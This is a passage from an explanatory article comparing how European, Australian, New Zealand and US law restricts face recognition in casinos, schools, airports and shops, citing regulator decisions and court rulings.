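### Consent and necessity in Europe

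Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies. The two most relevant exceptions are the person's explicit consent and a substantial public interest set out in EU or national law. The United Kingdom kept the article after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act 2018 lists the public interests that count, including preventing and detecting unlawful acts.

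People on a watchlist will not consent, and a pupil's consent is a weak legal basis, so most disputes are about whether the operator needs the system. A regulator first checks whether the cameras achieve the operator's aim, then looks for a less intrusive method. Finally, it weighs the cameras' extra benefit against the intrusion on everyone they scan. If badge readers keep out 90 of every 100 intruders and face scanners keep out 95, the operator has to show that stopping the extra five justifies scanning everyone.

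The UK regulator, the ICO, reasoned this way in February 2024 when it ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record staff working hours. The system covered more than 2,000 staff at 38 sites. The ICO found that Serco had not shown why ID cards or fobs would not work and had not offered staff a clear alternative. The Swedish and French decisions against schools relied on much the same argument.

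A watchlist is easier to defend, because a barred person won't show a badge that identifies him. In March 2023 the ICO closed its investigation of Facewatch, which runs watchlists for British shops, after the company made changes such as focusing on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences. Spain's regulator was stricter. In 2021 it fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning all its customers to find people whom courts had barred from its shops.

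A British casino with a short list of proven cheats has an arguable case for using face identification, but it would struggle to justify scanning everyone to find card counters, who break no law. Border checks are the easiest to justify because EU law requires them. Airlines usually have no such law to rely on and need passengers' consent, which is realistic as long as passengers can use a staffed desk instead of the camera.

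### Bunnings and Kmart in Australia

Almost any adult can walk into a casino, pub or large shop, and Australia has the most detailed rulings on face recognition in such places. Its Privacy Act treats face templates as sensitive information, which a company can normally collect only with consent and when it reasonably needs to. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, advises in a July 2026 guide that a sign alone will not generally establish consent. The law still applies if the company deletes the data at once, because holding a face in a computer's memory for a few milliseconds counts as collection.

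A company can scan faces without consent only under an exception. The main exceptions allow scanning that a law requires or authorises, and scanning to prevent a serious threat to safety or to deal with suspected unlawful activity or serious misconduct.

Bunnings, a hardware chain, relied on the second and third. It used face recognition in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021 to spot known offenders. The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled against the company in November 2024, but on 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned her finding that Bunnings had needed its customers' consent. Both Kind and the tribunal considered whether the system suited the problem, whether less intrusive alternatives were available, and whether the intrusion was proportionate.

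The facts were unusually favourable to Bunnings. Its records showed threats or abuse against staff in a store at least every two to three days, much of it from repeat offenders. The stores are large, with several entrances and drive-in access, and they sell axes and drills. Staff checked each match before acting, and the system deleted other customers' data within milliseconds. Listed offenders were only a small proportion of all offenders, but the tribunal accepted that removing them early prevented some violence.

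The tribunal still found that Bunnings had not properly told customers about the scanning and should have carried out a formal risk assessment, according to the OAIC. Kind did not appeal, and wrote in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* that retailers should not take the ruling as "a green light". Critics fear that retailers will, as the title of Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* suggests.

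Kmart, which has the same owner as Bunnings, used face recognition in 28 stores between 2020 and 2022 to catch people claiming fraudulent refunds. Kind ruled in August 2025 that this was unlawful (OAIC's *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited* (2025)). She found that the system was of "limited utility", that Kmart had less intrusive ways to tackle refund fraud, and that scanning thousands of people who weren't suspected of it was disproportionate (Capital Brief's *Kmart's use of facial recognition tech was unlawful*).

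Kmart's owner, Wesfarmers, replied that threatening incidents over refunds rose by 85 percent between August 2024 and March 2025, while other threatening incidents rose by 28 percent, according to iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*. The gap suggests refund desks have a particular problem, but it is weak evidence for the cameras because Kmart had stopped using them about two years before the rise. Kmart has asked the tribunal to review the ruling, and hearings are due in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

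On the reasoning in the Bunnings case, a casino with a record of violence by repeat offenders could probably justify a watchlist. South Australia's larger gaming venues don't need that argument, because state law requires them to have face recognition cameras. But according to the OAIC's guide, a law requiring venues to keep barred gamblers out is not enough unless it mentions face recognition or directly entails it. Venues in New South Wales may therefore have a weaker legal case until that state's requirement takes effect in 2028. A club could ask members for consent when they join, but that would not cover guests.

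### New Zealand's scale of benefits

New Zealand's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025*, from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, has legal force. It has applied to new systems since 3 November 2025 and to existing ones since 3 August 2026. An organisation must show that its biometric processing is effective and that no alternative with less privacy risk could reasonably achieve the same purpose as effectively. It must also adopt reasonable safeguards and have good grounds to believe that the processing is proportionate, taking into account its cultural effects on Māori.

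The words "as effectively" in New Zealand's rule help operators. Under the OAIC's reading of Australian law, an alternative can count against face recognition even if it works less well. For example, a pub that could catch 60 percent of barred gamblers with trained staff and 80 percent with cameras would find it easier to justify the cameras in New Zealand than in Australia.

Under the code, a public benefit, or a clear benefit to the people scanned, only has to outweigh the privacy risk, but a private benefit to the operator must outweigh it "to a substantial degree". A casino could argue that enforcing self-exclusion benefits the public as well as the gamblers on the list. If it used the same cameras to find card counters, the benefit would be almost entirely its own, so it would have to meet the higher standard.

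An operator that can't yet prove its system is effective may run a trial for up to six months and extend it once for up to six more. It must still have safeguards, meet the proportionality test and tell people about the trial. The code also limits what an operator can do with the data. For example, a casino could not use its cameras to detect a customer's health problems unless the customer specifically agreed, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometrics Processing Privacy Code Factsheet 1 Overview* (2025).

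### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act adds a second set of rules to those in the GDPR. It bans a few practices and sets requirements for a larger "high-risk" category.

The best-known ban prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The ban also covers anyone acting on behalf of the police, so it could apply to a casino that scanned its customers for the police, but it would not apply to a casino looking for its own barred customers.

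The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define a system as remote if it identifies people by comparing them with a database "without their active involvement, typically at a distance". Remote systems that are not banned are high-risk, whoever uses them. The text reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes one-to-one verification from the category.

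The European Commission's *Biometrics* page, for example, classifies cameras in a stadium's walls or ceiling as high-risk if they identify offenders after an incident. It does not classify a camera at the entrance that checks for banned fans as high-risk, because each visitor has to step in front of it to get in. The table applies this reasoning to the three venues.

| Use | Likely position under the AI Act |
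|---|---|
| Airport gate comparing a face with a passport | Not high-risk as remote identification |
| Boarding gate searching the faces of passengers who signed up | Probably not high-risk |
| School lunch till | Probably not high-risk |
| Camera that every casino visitor must face to get in | Probably not high-risk |
| Ceiling cameras over a casino floor or school corridor | High-risk |
| Teacher's photo of a whole class | Probably high-risk |
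| Police searching a departure hall live for wanted people | Banned unless an exception applies |
| Software that infers pupils' emotions | Banned except for medical or safety reasons |

The classroom photo is the hardest to classify. Pupils have registered, as have the concert-goers in another of the Commission's examples, who walk through a camera corridor without stopping. But the concert-goers use the corridor to get in, while a pupil at a desk is doing nothing to identify herself.

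The distinction between entrances and ceilings is odd for a casino, because a watchlist camera at the door scans every customer and could lead guards to stop an innocent one, just as a ceiling camera could. The GDPR still applies at the door, and under the draft guidelines, a high-risk classification does not make a system lawful. But the operator would not have to follow one of the Act's most useful safeguards, which requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from high-risk remote identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each guard wrongly accepted half of all false alarms, and they judged independently, a quarter would get past both. Two guards looking at the same pair of similar faces would probably accept more than a quarter but fewer than half.

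The police ban covers only part of an airport. The Act's introductory text excludes border control areas from "publicly accessible" places, so the ban applies in an open departure hall but not at passport control. The Act separately lists identifying people at borders as high-risk, except for verifying travel documents.

The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for biometrics and the other uses on the same list. Systems already in service on that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. AI components of the Entry/Exit System have until the end of 2030.

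A private casino that installed ceiling cameras in November 2027 could therefore run them for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a state school that did the same would have to meet them by August 2030. This gives suppliers a reason to sell before the requirements start to apply and buyers a reason to postpone upgrades, even though newer software would probably make fewer mistakes.

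### Lawsuits in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to tell people in writing that it is collecting their face geometry, why, and for how long, and to get a written release before collecting it. The company must also publish a deletion schedule and may not sell the data. People can sue the company themselves for $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or for their actual losses if those are higher.

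The leading case concerned fingerprints, which the same law covers. The Six Flags amusement park near Chicago scanned the thumb of a 14-year-old, Alexander Rosenbach, for his season pass, and his mother sued because the park had not obtained written consent. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that she did not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Six Flags later agreed to pay $36 million to settle the claims.

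In 2023 the same court decided that the fast-food chain White Castle could have violated the law separately each time it scanned an employee's finger. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In August 2024 the state legislature responded with an amendment that allows each person only one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric in the same way. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature is enough for consent. Judges then disagreed about whether the limit applied to suits already filed.

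The amendment makes an enormous difference to a venue with regular customers. If a casino negligently scanned 10,000 people once a week for a year, then

damages before the amendment = 10,000 × 52 × $1,000 = $520 million

damages after it = 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million

The Illinois law has no exception for security. A casino that scans everyone at the door needs a release from each visitor, including barred cheats, who are unlikely to sign one. But the law covers only private entities, and it exempts contractors working for state or local government. It therefore doesn't apply to public schools, and probably doesn't apply to a supplier running their lunch accounts. Nor does it bind the TSA or CBP, which are federal agencies. It also exempts many banks, and courts have extended that exemption to universities that make student loans. As a result, casinos face the greatest risk of a lawsuit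 under the law, and most pupils and air travellers aren't protected by it.

### Portland and New York City

Since January 2021, the city code of Portland, Oregon, has barred private entities from using face recognition in places of public accommodation, which include shops, hotels and places of entertainment. The ban exempts use needed to comply with other laws, unlocking one's own phone or computer, and face detection on social media. Anyone harmed can sue for actual damages or $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater.

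Portland's ban has a limited effect on airports, schools and casinos. It doesn't cover public school districts, because they are not private entities, and an airline that matches faces at the border can cite federal law. Oregon's constitution forbids casinos, and the state's existing ones are on tribal land. The ban therefore mainly affects ordinary shops and entertainment venues, though it shows that a city can impose one.

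New York City lets shops, restaurants and places of entertainment collect customers' biometric data if they post a clear notice at every customer entrance, a rule in force since July 2021. They may not sell the data or profit from sharing it. A customer can sue over a missing sign for $500, but must first give the business written notice and 30 days to put one up. The definition of a place of entertainment includes racetracks and would probably cover a casino. Government agencies are exempt.

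New York City's biometric law requires venues to post signs and restricts the sale of biometric data, but it does not regulate whom a venue puts on its watchlist. Starting in 2022, the owner of Madison Square Garden used face recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it, even when they had bought tickets and were not involved in the case. Customers sued, and in 2024 a federal judge dismissed their claim under the city's law, finding that the company had not profited from sharing the data in the way the law forbids.

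### The gap in federal law

The United States has no general federal law on face recognition or biometric privacy. Federal agencies must follow the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs the records they keep on citizens and permanent residents, and CBP has specific authority for its border photos. For private companies, the main federal tool is the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. The commission used it against Rite Aid, but only after the company had been scanning customers for years.

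Schools that receive federal money must follow a 1974 law on education records, which counts facial characteristics as personal information when a school keeps them in a pupil's record. The law mainly restricts disclosure and doesn't stop a school from collecting face data. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that pupils can't sue under it.

State protections vary. Texas, like Illinois, requires consent for commercial use of face geometry, but only the Texas attorney general can sue. That office won a $1.4 billion settlement from Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2024. Nevada, which has more big casinos than any other state, gives customers no right to sue like the one in Illinois. Jason Killinger had to rely on general claims such as false arrest after the Peppermill's software misidentified him.

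### Bans, conditions and operators' choice

In Europe, the law restricts face identification most in schools and least in government checks at airports, where the law requires it. New York State bans it completely only in schools. Schools in most other American states and in India have much more freedom. In the United States, the least restricted venue is probably a casino in a state without a biometric law. Such a casino needs neither consent nor proof that the system works. Casinos are also where a false match has led to handcuffs, so the American rules are weakest where mistakes can do the most damage to the person scanned.

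Supporters of bans argue that conditions on face identification are only as effective as their enforcement. A school inspector or a parent can see whether a banned camera system is there, but would need the supplier's data to judge whether a permitted one is accurate and proportionate. A ban also prevents the system from being used for new purposes later. Its main drawback is that it rules out good uses along with bad ones. In a city with Portland's rule, a casino could not use face identification to help self-excluded gamblers, even if every customer supported the idea.

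Supporters of leaving the decision to operators point out that venues know their own problems best and that customers who dislike the scanning can go elsewhere. This is reasonable for an optional, one-to-one check such as a faster hotel check-in. It works badly for watchlists, because the operator gets most of the benefit while wrongly matched visitors are harmed, and visitors can't choose a casino with a lower false match rate because no casino publishes its rate. It doesn't work for pupils, who have to attend school. Public opinion may also be turning against face recognition. The share of Australians who consider it one of their biggest privacy risks rose from 27 percent in 2023 to 45 percent in 2026, according to the OAIC's survey.

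Conditions on use let a regulator treat Bunnings and Kmart differently, which a ban can't do. But they depend on operators having evidence that their systems work, and few casinos or schools have measured this. A regulator that applied the necessity test strictly would have to refuse many of these operators. New Zealand's time-limited trials are a sensible answer, provided that the regulator checks the results and makes operators switch off systems that fail.
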